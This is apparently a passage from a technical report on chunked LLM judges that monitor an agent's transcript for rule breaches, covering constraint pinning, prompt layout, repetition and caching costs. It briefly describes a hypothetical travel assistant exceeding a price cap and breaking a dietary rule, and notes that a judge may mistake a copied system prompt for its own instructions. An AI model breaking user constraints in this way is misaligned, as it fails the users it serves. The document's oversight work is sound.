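A judge of a single step sees even less of a transcript than a chunk judge. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a checklist helps such a judge choose an agent's next action on a website. At each step, the judge scored five candidate actions, one of them correct. The checklist split the user's instruction into subgoals, usually three to five, and was repeated in the prompt at every step.

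The researchers' own judge, a small model trained for this purpose, estimates the probability of "Yes", "No" and "In Progress" for each item. For a checklist of L items, the score of an action is

r = (1/L) × Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)].

The "In Progress" label lets the judge give credit for work that isn't finished yet.

Kim and colleagues also prompted three general-purpose models with and without the checklist. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the judge ranks the correct action first, 1/2 when second, 1/3 when third, and so on. Ranking five actions at random would average about 0.457. With text alone, GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.454 and 0.476 without the checklist on three sets of tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark, about the same as random ranking, and between 0.633 and 0.661 with it. GPT-4o improved from between 0.558 and 0.598 to between 0.674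 and 0.703. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B usually gained less, and it did slightly worse with the checklist on one set of tasks from another benchmark, WebArena. Including tests that added screenshots, the checklist improved the ranking in 23 of 24 comparisons.

The results were weaker when the judge had to rank the correct action first at every step of a run. The share of runs in which it did so rose in 15 of the 24 comparisons, stayed the same in seven and fell in two. It never exceeded 15.4%. The paper says all the prompted models improved on this measure, but its table shows no gain for Qwen from the checklist on text alone.

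The checklist helped even though the judges' prompts apparently included the user's instruction in both conditions. This gives some support for pinning extracted constraints next to the user's own words. But the control condition had no checklist at any step, so this experiment also can't show whether the benefit came from having a checklist or from repeating it. The benchmark supplied reference checklists, and a list that a model writes for an ordinary transcript might be worse. The judges were also ranking actions by progress towards a goal, which is a different task from spotting breaches.

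### Errors that remain with the constraint in the prompt

Pinning can at most put the right constraint in front of the judge. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) measures how well judges do once they have it. Each judge received an instruction, a response and an explicit list of constraints, and had to label each constraint "yes" (satisfied), "partial" or "no". The benchmark has 653 constraints from 141 instructions. The instructions average about 100 words, so the judge has little text to keep track of.

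Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate judge, at 85.8%. That is only 0.8 percentage points more than a judge would score by answering "yes" to everything, because the responses satisfied 555 of the 653 constraints. Eight of the eleven combinations of model and reasoning setting scored below this 85.0% baseline, so they must have wrongly marked down more satisfied constraints than the number of partial or violated ones they correctly identified.

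Macro-F1 is a fairer measure here. For each of the three labels, it combines the share of cases the judge finds with how often the judge is right when it uses that label, then averages the three scores equally. Answering "yes" every time would score about 0.31. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, scored 0.637, so judges do find violations, but not very reliably. They were worst at partial compliance, which most judges labelled "yes" more often than "partial".

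Checking three constraints in each of the travel conversation's six chunks would take 18 labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning was 82.8% accurate, and at that rate about three of them would be wrong. A price cap is easier to check than many of the constraints in the benchmark, so the real number might be lower, but it is unlikely to be zero over many transcripts.

Judges also gave inconsistent labels when Lee and colleagues ran each one five times on identical input, with randomness turned on. The label changed at least once for 3% of constraints with the most consistent judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, and for 35% with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. Changing only the layout of the prompt, including the order of the constraints or sections, changed 3% to 11% of labels. So when two chunk judges disagree about similar conduct, the cause may be chance or formatting. An evaluator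 can at least rule out formatting by keeping the pinned block identical in every chunk, apart from any updates to the constraints.

Longer lists of constraints didn't seem to make the labels less stable. For most models, repeated runs disagreed most often when an instruction had only two constraints. Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer list may break the task into clearer parts. But the average instruction had fewer than five constraints, so this is weak evidence about a system prompt with fifty rules.

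### Prompts that lose part of their text

A pinned block can do harm if it makes the prompt so long that software cuts part of it off. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' choices between two pieces of code with developers' choices. For six judges with small context windows (2,048 to 4,096 tokens), it reports accuracy separately for prompts that fitted and prompts that had to be truncated.

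Accuracy was lower on the truncated prompts in 16 of 18 comparisons. Atla Selene 1, a model trained to act as a judge, fell from 47% to 18% accuracy on code completion. Skywork Critic, another trained judge, fell by only one point on chat responses. Both exceptions came from GRM-Gemma-2B, a model that gives each response a numerical score. Its accuracy on code completion rose from 55% to 100%, but this result is probably based on very few examples.

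This is weak evidence about losing instructions in particular. The truncated prompts came from different, longer examples, which may have been harder to judge even in full. Mittal and colleagues also don't report which part of each prompt was cut, so the judges may have lost some of the code instead of the instructions.

Few current models have windows that small, but a larger window can overflow too, for instance if one chunk of the travel conversation contained a few very long search results. It would be better for the call to fail with an error than for the software to drop the oldest text, which could well be the pinned block.

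### What a direct test would need

For arbitrary rules such as the $200 cap, the outcome of a direct test is obvious, because a judge can't know the limit unless it is told. A judge may be able to enforce other rules, such as not inventing prices, without being told, because it would expect any assistant to follow them. The test should include both kinds and report them separately, since a set of mostly arbitrary limits would overstate how much pinning helps with rules of ordinary good conduct.

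The judges should read identical chunks with no pinned block, with the original system prompt and user messages, with extracted constraints, and with both. Another group could get the rules only in the first chunk and pass on a summary, as in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*. Another condition should add irrelevant text of the same length as the block, to test whether extra length alone makes judges less accurate.

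To count missed violations, human annotators would also have to label the chunks that no judge flagged, which they did not do in Counsel. They should work from the full transcript, not the extracted list the judges use. If that list left out the vegetarian rule, annotators relying on it would pass the second steakhouse too, and the judge would appear to be right.

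## Where in the judge's prompt the repeated text should go

An evaluator can put the repeated text before the chunk, after it, or in both places. The order matters because a language model's computation for each token can use earlier text but not later text. Putting the rules first lets the judge use them as it processes every turn, but the whole chunk then separates them from the verdict. If the rules come last, they are next to the verdict, but the judge has processed the conversation without them.

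No published experiment appears to compare these layouts for models that judge transcript chunks. Most of the relevant studies tested models on looking up facts, solving problems or following instructions, and only a few tested judges.

### The "lost in the middle" effect

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared. Models were most accurate when it came first or last and least accurate when it was in the middle. Changing its position could lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. With 20 or 30 passages, the model's worst results were below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

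A second experiment used little natural language. The models had to find one random identifier in a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs and return the value next to it. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly, but several other models again did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list.

In both experiments the question came after the data, so Liu and colleagues also tried putting it both before and after. Accuracy on the lookup task became nearly perfect. The 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had scored as low as 45.6% on 300 pairs, now scored 100%. On the Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose slightly when the answer was in the first passage and fell slightly when it was elsewhere. Checking hotel prices against a cap is more like the lookup task, while deciding whether the assistant misled the user is more like answering from passages. Stating the rules before the chunk as well might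 therefore help more with simple limits than with rules that need interpretation, though this is a guess.

The U-shaped curve is about the position of the evidence, not the instructions. In a chunk judge's prompt, the evidence is the breach, and the evaluator doesn't choose where it falls. The $240 hotel at turn 37 is in the middle of chunk 4 wherever the evaluator puts the repeated block. Shorter chunks would leave less text around it.

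These models are also old, and not all of them showed the U shape. The smallest Llama 2 model that Liu and colleagues tested showed a bias only towards the end of its input. *HELMET* (2024), which extended the test to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with text at the end of the input, and often did better with facts in the middle than at the start.

### Moving the task itself

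Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the task instead of the evidence. They put a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long prompt and filled the rest with other text, such as other maths problems with worked solutions. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash, a model from Xiaomi, solved 96% of the problems when they came at the end and 8% when they came in the middle. The researchers also tried a copy in both places, with these results at 64,000 tokens:

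| Model | Task at the end | Task in the middle | Task in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94% | 0% | 84% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | 96% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | 56% | 78% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% | 92% | 96% |

At 8,000 tokens, the copy at the end brought all nine models in the study to within four points of their accuracy with the task at the end alone. At 64,000 tokens, it fully restored MiMo and Kimi to that level but left Qwen 10 points short and GLM 12 points short. Each figure comes from 50 problems, so these shortfalls are five and six problems and could be chance. The copy still recovered most of the accuracy Qwen and GLM had lost.

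Much of the failure seems to come from the filler text. MiMo did slightly better with the task in the middle than at the end when the filler was ordinary prose. But when the filler was solved maths problems and the task was in the middle of 64,000 tokens, 98% of MiMo's errors matched the answer to one of those problems. The model had apparently confused them with the problem it was meant to solve. Transcripts carry a similar risk, since they are full of requests and instructions that a judge could confuse with its own.

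Newer models do better, but not in every setting. With solved problems as filler at 64,000 tokens, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 stayed within four points of their accuracy at the end, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro dropped by 32 points. With unanswered problems as filler, all four dropped by 16 to 56 points, depending on the model and length.

Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the copy at the end as a proven remedy, because it makes the task more recent, more prominent and more often repeated at the same time. Repetition alone produced some of the improvement. At 8,000 tokens, with unanswered problems as filler, stating the task twice in the middle raised MiMo-v2-Flash's score from 22% to 70% and Kimi k2.5's from 40% to 92%. They also never put the task at the beginning, so their results don't show whether placing a block before the chunk would hurt performance as placing the task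 in the middle did.

The distance between the instructions and the text they apply to may also matter. In one test in *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long-document tasks, models were better at filling gaps in a document with the right sentences when the instructions were closer to the gap. A breach can occur anywhere in a chunk, so no single position for the block is close to every possible breach. But Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* that position had little effect on safety behaviour, although they checked this in only one model.

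### Rules that apply throughout

Most studies of position ask the model a question and have it find one target. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that a standing rule is different, because it applies all the time and doesn't answer any particular question. A chunk judge has to handle both, because it must apply the $200 cap to the whole chunk and find the booking that exceeds it.

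Studies of how well models follow rules fit the U-shaped curve less neatly. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between an instruction's place in a list of ten and whether models followed it. So the order of a few constraints inside the pinned block probably doesn't matter much, though it could matter more in a system prompt with fifty rules.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) compared placing the same instruction in the system message, the user's message or a tool description with repeating it. Compliance ranged from 26% for the tool description to 65% for the repeated instruction. But what the instruction asked for explained 36% of the variation in compliance, compared with 9% for where it appeared. This fits the MultiChallenge result, in which a specific question helped the judge more than a copy of the user's rule. An evaluator with limited time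 would probably do better to work on the wording of the constraints before their position.

An evaluator also has to choose whether to put the repeated text in the judge's system message or its user message. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared the two placements for models writing essays under as many as 160 rules. With 160 rules, moving them to the user message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 5. These results don't support a general rule, and an evaluator who switches judges may need to check the placement again.

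A constraint's position in the transcript can also affect whether it gets into the block. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), models condensed a long context that contained a side constraint, and the constraint survived more often the later it appeared. In the travel conversation, a running summary would therefore be most likely to lose the $200 cap from turn 1. If a model extracts the constraints for the block, a person checking the list should pay particular attention to the earliest turns.

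### Length and order in judging

The evidence from judges is mostly about the length of the prompt. The long-context comparison in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, from the first section, used pairs of responses from a benchmark called LongRewardBench. Its full results by length are less smooth than the endpoints given there suggest:

| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
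| Number of items | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% |
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% |

GPT-5.6 showed no downward trend, despite a dip at 16,000 tokens. The last column is weak evidence, because only nine of its 17 items fit within Kev-4B's limit. GPT-5.6 got eight of the nine right and Kev-4B got four. With so few items, the 95% intervals overlap, at about 52% to 100% for GPT-5.6 and 14% to 79% for Kev-4B.

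The shorter prompts give better evidence against the small model. Kev-4B lost nearly 19 points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, with 59 items at each length, which left it not far above the 50% it would get by guessing. The travel assistant's 25,000-token prompts would be well into the range where it did badly. They couldn't be cut to 4,000 tokens, because the pinned block alone has 5,000. With a judge like this, the evaluator would have to shorten the block drastically, for instance by asking about one constraint per call, before the block's position became the main concern.

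This comparison didn't vary the position of the judging criteria and used different items at different lengths, so it can't show whether the weaker judges lost track of the criteria or of the evidence. VitaBench doesn't settle this either, although its judge was slightly less accurate when it read full runs instead of windows.

Judges do respond to order in other ways. In another part of *To Jev or Not to Jev*, each judge chose between two responses, then judged the same pair in the opposite order. Swapping the responses changed 38.6% of Kev-4B's verdicts, 29.3% of Haiku 5.5's and 9.7% of GPT-5.6's. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.6 changed only 1.4%. These pairs came from JudgeBench, whose items are much shorter than a transcript chunk, and the swap moved the responses instead of the rules. Even so, a strong judge that reasons before it answers may well be less sensitive to the position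 of the block too.

The closest thing to a direct test is the one by Lee and colleagues in the previous section. It shows that layout can affect verdicts, but not which layout produces more accurate verdicts.

Published judge prompts differ in where they put the rubric. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, puts it before the evidence. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts general instructions first, then the original request, the response and finally the rubric.

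### Repeating the prompt

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025), a study from Google, tested repetition more broadly by giving models the entire prompt twice in a row. It used seven models and seven benchmarks, three of which had two versions, for a total of 70 tests. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition gave significantly better results in 47 tests and significantly worse results in none. This is a strong result, because chance alone would have produced about seven significant differences at the study's lenient threshold, counting both improvements and declines.

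Repeating the prompt helped most when the prompt's original order had put the model at a disadvantage. In one task, the model read a list of 50 names before the instruction to give the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21% to 97%. On multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the options came before the question. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the benefit didn't come from the extra length.

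When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, the benefit of repetition nearly disappeared. Repetition helped in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Chance would produce about three significant differences in 28 tests, so this isn't much of an effect. The researchers attribute this to models often restating the request when they begin reasoning. An evaluator could therefore ask the judge to quote the relevant constraint before giving its verdict on a booking, which would put the rule close to the verdict without a second copy of the block.

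Repeating the whole prompt isn't practical for the travel assistant, because two copies of a 25,000-token prompt won't fit in a 32,768-token window. The evaluator could repeat only the block, with one copy before the chunk and one after it. The judge could then use the first copy to interpret the turns, and reread the block with the turns in mind. Leviathan and colleagues left repeating only part of a long prompt to future work.

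Earlier studies of partial repetition disagree. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question on three sets of reading questions and found no benefit or harm. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) tested 64,000-token conversations and found that repeating the task near the end helped models return to the required answer format, compared with stating it only at the top. Distance may explain the difference, since most reading questions come with much shorter texts. If so, a reminder after a 20,000-token chunk is more likely to help than one after a single page. Reminding the judge of the format is useful either way, because a verdict is lost if software can't parse it.

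### What Anthropic recommends

For prompts of 20,000 tokens or more, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to put long documents near the top, above the question, instructions and examples. A copy of the guide from June 2026 says that putting the question at the end can improve responses by "up to 30% in tests", especially with several complex documents. That figure is a best case, and the advice concerns work with documents in general, not judging.

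For a chunk judge, the advice would put the chunk first and the judge's instructions after it. The right place for the assistant's system prompt is less clear, because the judge reads those instructions as a description of what the assistant had to do. An evaluator could reasonably put the system prompt at the top with the chunk and leave only the constraints, the question and the answer format for the end.

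Anthropic also suggests enclosing each document in tags. This seems especially useful here because a copied system prompt may begin with an instruction to act as a travel assistant. The judge might take this as an instruction to itself if the copied prompt isn't clearly labeled, particularly if it comes at the end of the judge's prompt.

### Before the chunk, after it, or both

Chunking already removes much of the distance between the system prompt and the verdict. If the judge read the whole travel conversation at once, up to 120,000 tokens could separate the two, compared with at most 20,000 in a chunk prompt. Each turn has about 2,000 tokens, so the distances for the two breaches in chunk 4 can be estimated by counting turns. The last layout below puts the full block first and ends with a 200-token reminder of the constraints, the question and the answer format.

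| Layout | Prompt length | Room for the answer | Rules to steakhouse (turn 33) | Rules to hotel (turn 37) | Rules to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block before | 25,000 | 7,768 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| Block after | 25,000 | 7,768 | 14,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Full block in both places | 30,000 | 2,768 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Block before, reminder after | 25,200 | 7,568 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0 |

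The distances run from the nearest edge of the block or reminder to the nearest edge of the turn.

Putting the block only before the chunk is simple, and it is the cheapest layout where the provider offers prefix caching. However, the block is then far from the verdict, which could matter for small judges and for those that answer without reasoning. Putting the block only after the chunk follows Anthropic's advice and agrees with the results from Zhang and colleagues, but the judge then reads the turns before the rules. Putting a full copy in both places avoids both problems but leaves too little room for a judge that reasons at length.

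Putting the full block before the chunk and a short reminder after it looks like the best default. This adds 200 tokens per chunk and keeps some statement of the rules close to both breaches and to the verdict. The evidence for it comes mostly from tasks other than judging, so it might make little difference, especially with a strong judge that reasons. It is unlikely to do much harm if the reminder is correct.

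An outdated reminder could mislead the judge, however, because models tend to give the last instruction more weight. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed conflicting instructions in realistic text and found that the later one won more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Suppose the user raised the cap from $200 to $260 at turn 42, and the assistant booked a $240 hotel at turn 45. If the reminder at the end of the chunk 5 prompt still gave the cap as $200, the judge would read the old figure after the new one and might wrongly flag the booking. If the old cap appeared only in a block at the beginning, the user's message would come later and might correct it.

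The evaluator can compare layouts by running the judge they intend to use on the same chunks in each layout, using chunks in which people have already marked the breaches and the permitted conduct. They should run each layout several times, because verdicts vary by chance. The test should include breaches near the beginning, middle and end of chunks. Otherwise a layout could look better just because most of the breaches were close to the repeated text.

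## What the repetition costs in tokens

Each copy of the pinned block adds input tokens that the evaluator has to pay for. It also leaves less room for the transcript in the judge's prompt, so a longer block means smaller chunks and more calls.

Let N be the number of tokens in the transcript, P the number in the pinned block, and B the most input the evaluator will give the judge in one call. Each call has room for B − P tokens of transcript, so the number of calls is

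K = N / (B − P), rounded up.

The total input is N + K × P. If every chunk fills its call exactly, this equals

N × B / (B − P).

For the travel conversation, N is 120,000, P is 5,000 and B is 25,000. The judge needs six calls and 150,000 tokens, 25% more than the transcript alone. If the block grew to 15,000 tokens, each call would have room for only 10,000 tokens of conversation, so the judge would need 12 calls and 300,000 tokens, 2.5 times the transcript. Tripling the block would multiply the repeated text by six, from 30,000 tokens to 180,000.

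The overhead depends on how large P is compared with B. A judge that could reliably read 65,000 tokens at a time would need only two calls and 130,000 tokens. Small judges benefit most from short chunks, but repeated text also takes up the largest share of their input.

Asking about each of eight rubric items in a separate call multiplies these totals by eight, to 1.2 million tokens with the 5,000-token block and 2.4 million with the longer one. Leaving the other seven items out of each call would reduce the first total only to about 1.15 million, because the whole rubric is just 1,200 tokens.

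The main providers also charge for the judge's answers, typically five or six times as much per token as for input. At five times the price, six answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost as much as 30,000 tokens of input, the same as all six copies of the block.

### How prefix caching works

A model computes intermediate values, called key-value states, for each token in a prompt and uses them to process later text. Later text doesn't affect these values, so if two prompts begin with the same 5,000 tokens, the provider can save the values for those tokens from the first prompt and reuse them for the second. Providers call this prefix caching or prompt caching and charge less for the reused part.

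Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a process that works like this for a chunk judge:

1. The evaluator marks the end of the text that will stay the same, at a point called a breakpoint.
2. When a call arrives, Anthropic's system checks whether it has recently saved an identical opening up to that point.
3. If it has, it reuses the saved values and processes only the rest of the prompt.
4. If it hasn't, it processes the whole prompt and saves the marked part once the response starts.

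Caching shouldn't affect the verdicts, since OpenAI says it doesn't change how the model generates its output. Cached text still takes up the same room in the prompt, so the number of calls stays the same.

The table gives standard prices per million tokens in late 2026, from Anthropic's guide, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google's price list for the Gemini API.

| Model | Normal input | Writing to the cache | Reading from it | Minimum length | Default lifetime |
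|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $0.20 | 512 tokens | 5 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | 512 tokens | 5 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $10.00 | $0.40 | 1,024 tokens | 30 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $2.50 | $0.10 | 1,024 tokens | 30 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | no surcharge listed | $0.075 | 4,096 tokens | varies |

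The Gemini 3.8 Flash prices double on 1 January 2027. For Gemini 4 models, Google's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists cache reads at 5% of the input price. Cache writes for two of these models, Neon and Hydrogen, will cost 1.25 times the normal input price from 12 January 2027.

Anthropic keeps the saved text for five minutes and restarts that period at no extra charge whenever a call uses the text. The period runs from the start of the call, so if the judge takes four minutes to answer, the next call has to begin within about a minute of the answer. Evaluators can pay more to keep the text longer. Anthropic charges twice the input price for an hour, and OpenAI charges 2.5 times the input price for 12 hours.

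Google's *Context caching* describes two kinds of caching. Implicit caching is automatic, but Google doesn't guarantee that it will save money. Explicit caching guarantees a saving and keeps the text for an hour by default, but Google charges for storage. Storing the travel assistant's block for an hour on Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost a quarter of a cent.

### What the travel assistant's block costs with caching

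Let w be the price of writing to the cache and r the price of reading from it, both relative to normal input. The first of K calls writes the block and the others read it, so the block costs as much as

P × (w + (K − 1) × r)

tokens of normal input. For Claude Opus 5.5, w is 1.25 and r is 0.05. Six calls with the 5,000-token block therefore cost 5,000 × (1.25 + 5 × 0.05), or 7,500 tokens, instead of 30,000.

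At $4 per million tokens, the judge's input would cost 48 cents for the transcript alone, 60 cents with the block repeated at full price, and 51 cents with the block cached. Over 10,000 such conversations, the repetition would cost $1,200 without caching and $300 with it.

Caching saves much more when the block is long. The 15,000-token version would be billed as 27,000 tokens over 12 calls instead of 180,000. That brings the total to 147,000, slightly less than the total for the short block without caching, though the evaluator would still pay for 12 answers instead of six.

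If writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, caching saves money by the second call. With the longer cache lifetimes that Anthropic and OpenAI offer, it takes three calls.

An evaluator judging many conversations with the same assistant can save more. The system prompt and rubric, 4,700 tokens together, are the same in every conversation, and only the user's 300-token request changes. If the shared text comes first and has its own cache breakpoint, later conversations can read it from the cache from their first call. The block would cost about 1,860 tokens per conversation instead of 7,500, as long as the calls come often enough to keep the shared text from expiring.

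Other pricing rules can matter more than caching. Google charges half price for batch requests on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The input for judging the travel conversation would cost 5.6 cents in a batch without caching, compared with 9.6 cents at the standard price with caching. Anthropic also offers a batch discount, which evaluators can combine with caching.

For Claude Haiku 5.5, splitting the transcript is cheaper than judging it whole. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for prompts over 100,000 tokens, so one call with the whole conversation and the block would cost 6.25 cents, while the six chunk prompts would cost 1.5 cents even without caching.

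### What stops the cache from working

The saved text must match from the first token. If each prompt opens with a note such as "turns 31 to 40 of 60", the prompts differ almost immediately and the judge can't reuse the block that follows. The position note and any list of rubric statuses like VitaBench's, which changes with every window, should go after the block.

Caching can cost more than not caching if the breakpoint is in the wrong place. Anthropic's automatic setting puts it at the end of the prompt, which for a chunk judge is after the chunk. Each call would then write all 25,000 tokens to the cache at the higher price, and no later call could reuse them. The six calls would cost as much as 187,500 tokens at the normal price, or 75 cents on Opus 5.5, compared with 60 cents without caching. OpenAI's implicit mode has the same problem on its newer models. An explicit breakpoint at the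 end of the block avoids the problem with either provider.

Sending all the calls at once also keeps them from using the cache, because the saved block isn't available until the first response starts. If all six calls try to write the block, it is billed as 37,500 tokens instead of 30,000. To avoid this, the evaluator can send one call, wait for its response to start, and then send the other five together. It can also store the block in advance. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* suggests doing this with a request whose output limit is zero, and OpenAI has a setting for it.

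Changing a setting between calls can also make caching fail. On Anthropic's models, changing the tool definitions invalidates the whole cache, and changing the reasoning effort can invalidate some or all of it, so the calls for all the chunks should use the same settings. A block below the minimum length isn't cached either, and Anthropic returns no error. The evaluator can check whether the cache is working from the token counts returned with each response.

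### Which order costs least

When the evaluator asks about one rubric item at a time, the judge receives each chunk eight times, so caching the chunk matters more than caching the block. The table compares input costs on Opus 5.5, ignoring the few tokens that name each item. "Equivalent tokens" means the number of normal input tokens that would cost the same.

| Order in the prompt | Calls | Equivalent tokens | Cost |
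|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk, pinned block | 6 | 150,000 | $0.60 |
| Pinned block, chunk | 6 | 127,500 | $0.51 |
| Any order, without caching | 48 | 1,200,000 | $4.80 |
| Pinned block, rubric item, chunk | 48 | 978,000 | $3.91 |
| Chunk, pinned block, rubric item | 48 | 240,000 | $0.96 |
| Pinned block, chunk, rubric item | 48 | 210,000 | $0.84 |

With one call per chunk, putting the chunk first costs nine cents more, because the six prompts then open with different text and have nothing to reuse. With eight calls per chunk, all eight share the same chunk and block, so the order of those two makes little difference. The rubric item has to come last, because otherwise the judge has to process the chunk again for every item.

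The cheapest order needs one breakpoint after the block and another after the chunk, so that the first call on a new chunk can reuse the block and the other seven can reuse both. The input for judging the items separately then costs about 1.65 times as much as the input for judging the whole rubric in one call, instead of eight times as much. That makes one item per call realistic, although the judge still has to write 48 answers.

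These differences are small enough that the block should usually go wherever it gives the most accurate judgments. Adding the 200-token reminder after each chunk, as suggested in the previous section, would cost about half a cent per conversation.

OpenAI's guide gives an example of a judge prompt with the rubric and some labelled examples first and the conversation last. According to the guide, one deployment built this way read about 70% of its input tokens from the cache. With one call per chunk, the travel judge would read only about 17% of its input from the cache, because the chunks are four times as long as the repeated block.

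### Shortening the block

The evaluator could replace the 3,500-token system prompt with a 700-token list of its rules. This would cut the block from 5,000 tokens to 2,200, and the total over six calls from 30,000 tokens to 13,200 without caching. With caching on Opus 5.5, the cost would drop from the equivalent of 7,500 tokens to 3,300, saving less than two cents. That saving is small given the risk of omitting or misstating a rule. The number of calls would stay at six unless the block shrank to 1,000 tokens.

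On Gemini 3.8 Flash, the shorter block could cost more than the original. It is below the 4,096-token minimum for caching, so all six copies would be billed at full price, for a total of 13,200 tokens. With caching, the original block would cost the equivalent of 7,500 full-price tokens.

OpenAI gives a formula for when a block below the minimum length M would be cheaper if it were expanded to M. In the notation used here, expanding it is cheaper when its length is more than

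M × (r + (w − r) / K).

For six calls to GPT-6.2 Sol, this comes to 256 tokens, so a block of 300 tokens would cost slightly more than one of 1,024. Adding filler would save only a small fraction of a cent per conversation, so it isn't worth doing. But an evaluator with useful examples of correct and incorrect verdicts could include them at no extra cost.

Another option is selective pinning, in which each chunk comes with only the rules relevant to it. A chunk about flights wouldn't need the rules on restaurants. Suppose this reduced the average block to 2,000 tokens, including 1,500 for the rubric and the user's request, which would stay the same across chunks and could be cached. The block would be billed as about 5,250 tokens per conversation instead of 7,500, saving less than a cent on Opus 5.5. Having Haiku 5.5 read the chunks to choose the rules would cost more than this saves.

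Selective pinning makes more sense when the rules are long. If it cut a 15,000-token block to 3,000 tokens, the judge would need six calls instead of 12. With 1,000-token answers, the evaluator would save about 16 cents and spend about two cents choosing the rules.

No published study appears to have measured how selective pinning affects verdicts. Selection may leave out a rule that applies to the chunk, especially one that requires an action. If the assistant forgets to read the total price back before paying, the chunk may contain nothing about reading prices back, so a keyword search wouldn't connect it with the rule. It would be safer to repeat short, general rules in every chunk and select only among long, specialised ones, such as the refund terms of different airlines.

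### Judging every chunk in one session

The evaluator could also give the judge the block once and then send the chunks one after another in the same conversation. This looks cheaper, but providers charge for the whole conversation so far at every call. If each chunk has c tokens, the total input, ignoring the judge's own answers, is

K × P + c × K × (K + 1) / 2.

For the travel conversation, this comes to 450,000 tokens, three times as many as with fresh calls. With caching on Opus 5.5, they would cost the same as 172,500 uncached tokens, or 69 cents, compared with 51 cents for fresh calls. The last prompt would also contain the full 120,000-token transcript, so the judge would no longer be reading short chunks. A judge with a 32,768-token window would run out of room at the second chunk.

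Earlier verdicts in the session can also influence later ones. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this with 12 models on yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. The models judged each item either in a new conversation or after a history of 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. In each history, the answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

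The history shifted the models' answers by about five percentage points on average, and the effect was significant for 10 of the 12 models. It was about twice as large for items that a model had answered inconsistently without any history. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. Histories of mostly "no" had about 1.5 times the effect of histories of mostly "yes".

Temkit describes the shift as a move towards the majority answer. Under the formula printed in the paper, the reported average would mean a shift away from the majority, but the paper also calls a model with a positive score "contrarian", so the sign in the formula is probably a mistake. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the software couldn't read a clear answer in about 7% of responses. Under the least favourable assumption about those responses, the effect is only about a seventh as large.

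Transcript chunks are much longer than these items and, unlike them, belong to the same conversation. The models also had little room to reason, since their answers were limited to 100 tokens. Still, a judge that has passed chunks 1 to 3 might be slightly more inclined to pass chunk 4, which contains both of the travel assistant's breaches.

Temkit recommends a new conversation for each item or, failing that, mixing items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no". Mixing isn't practical for a transcript, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which chunks contain breaches. Starting a new conversation for each chunk avoids the problem and uses fewer tokens. If a later judge needs facts from earlier chunks, the evaluator can pass them on without the verdicts.

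## Constraints added, changed or withdrawn during the conversation

The travel assistant's user changes the rules twice, so no single undated list of rules is right for all six chunks. The fair standard is to judge each turn by the constraints in force at that turn. Let start(c) be the turn in which the system prompt or the user states constraint c, and end(c) the turn in which someone withdraws or replaces it. Then c is in force at turn t if

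start(c) ≤ t < end(c).

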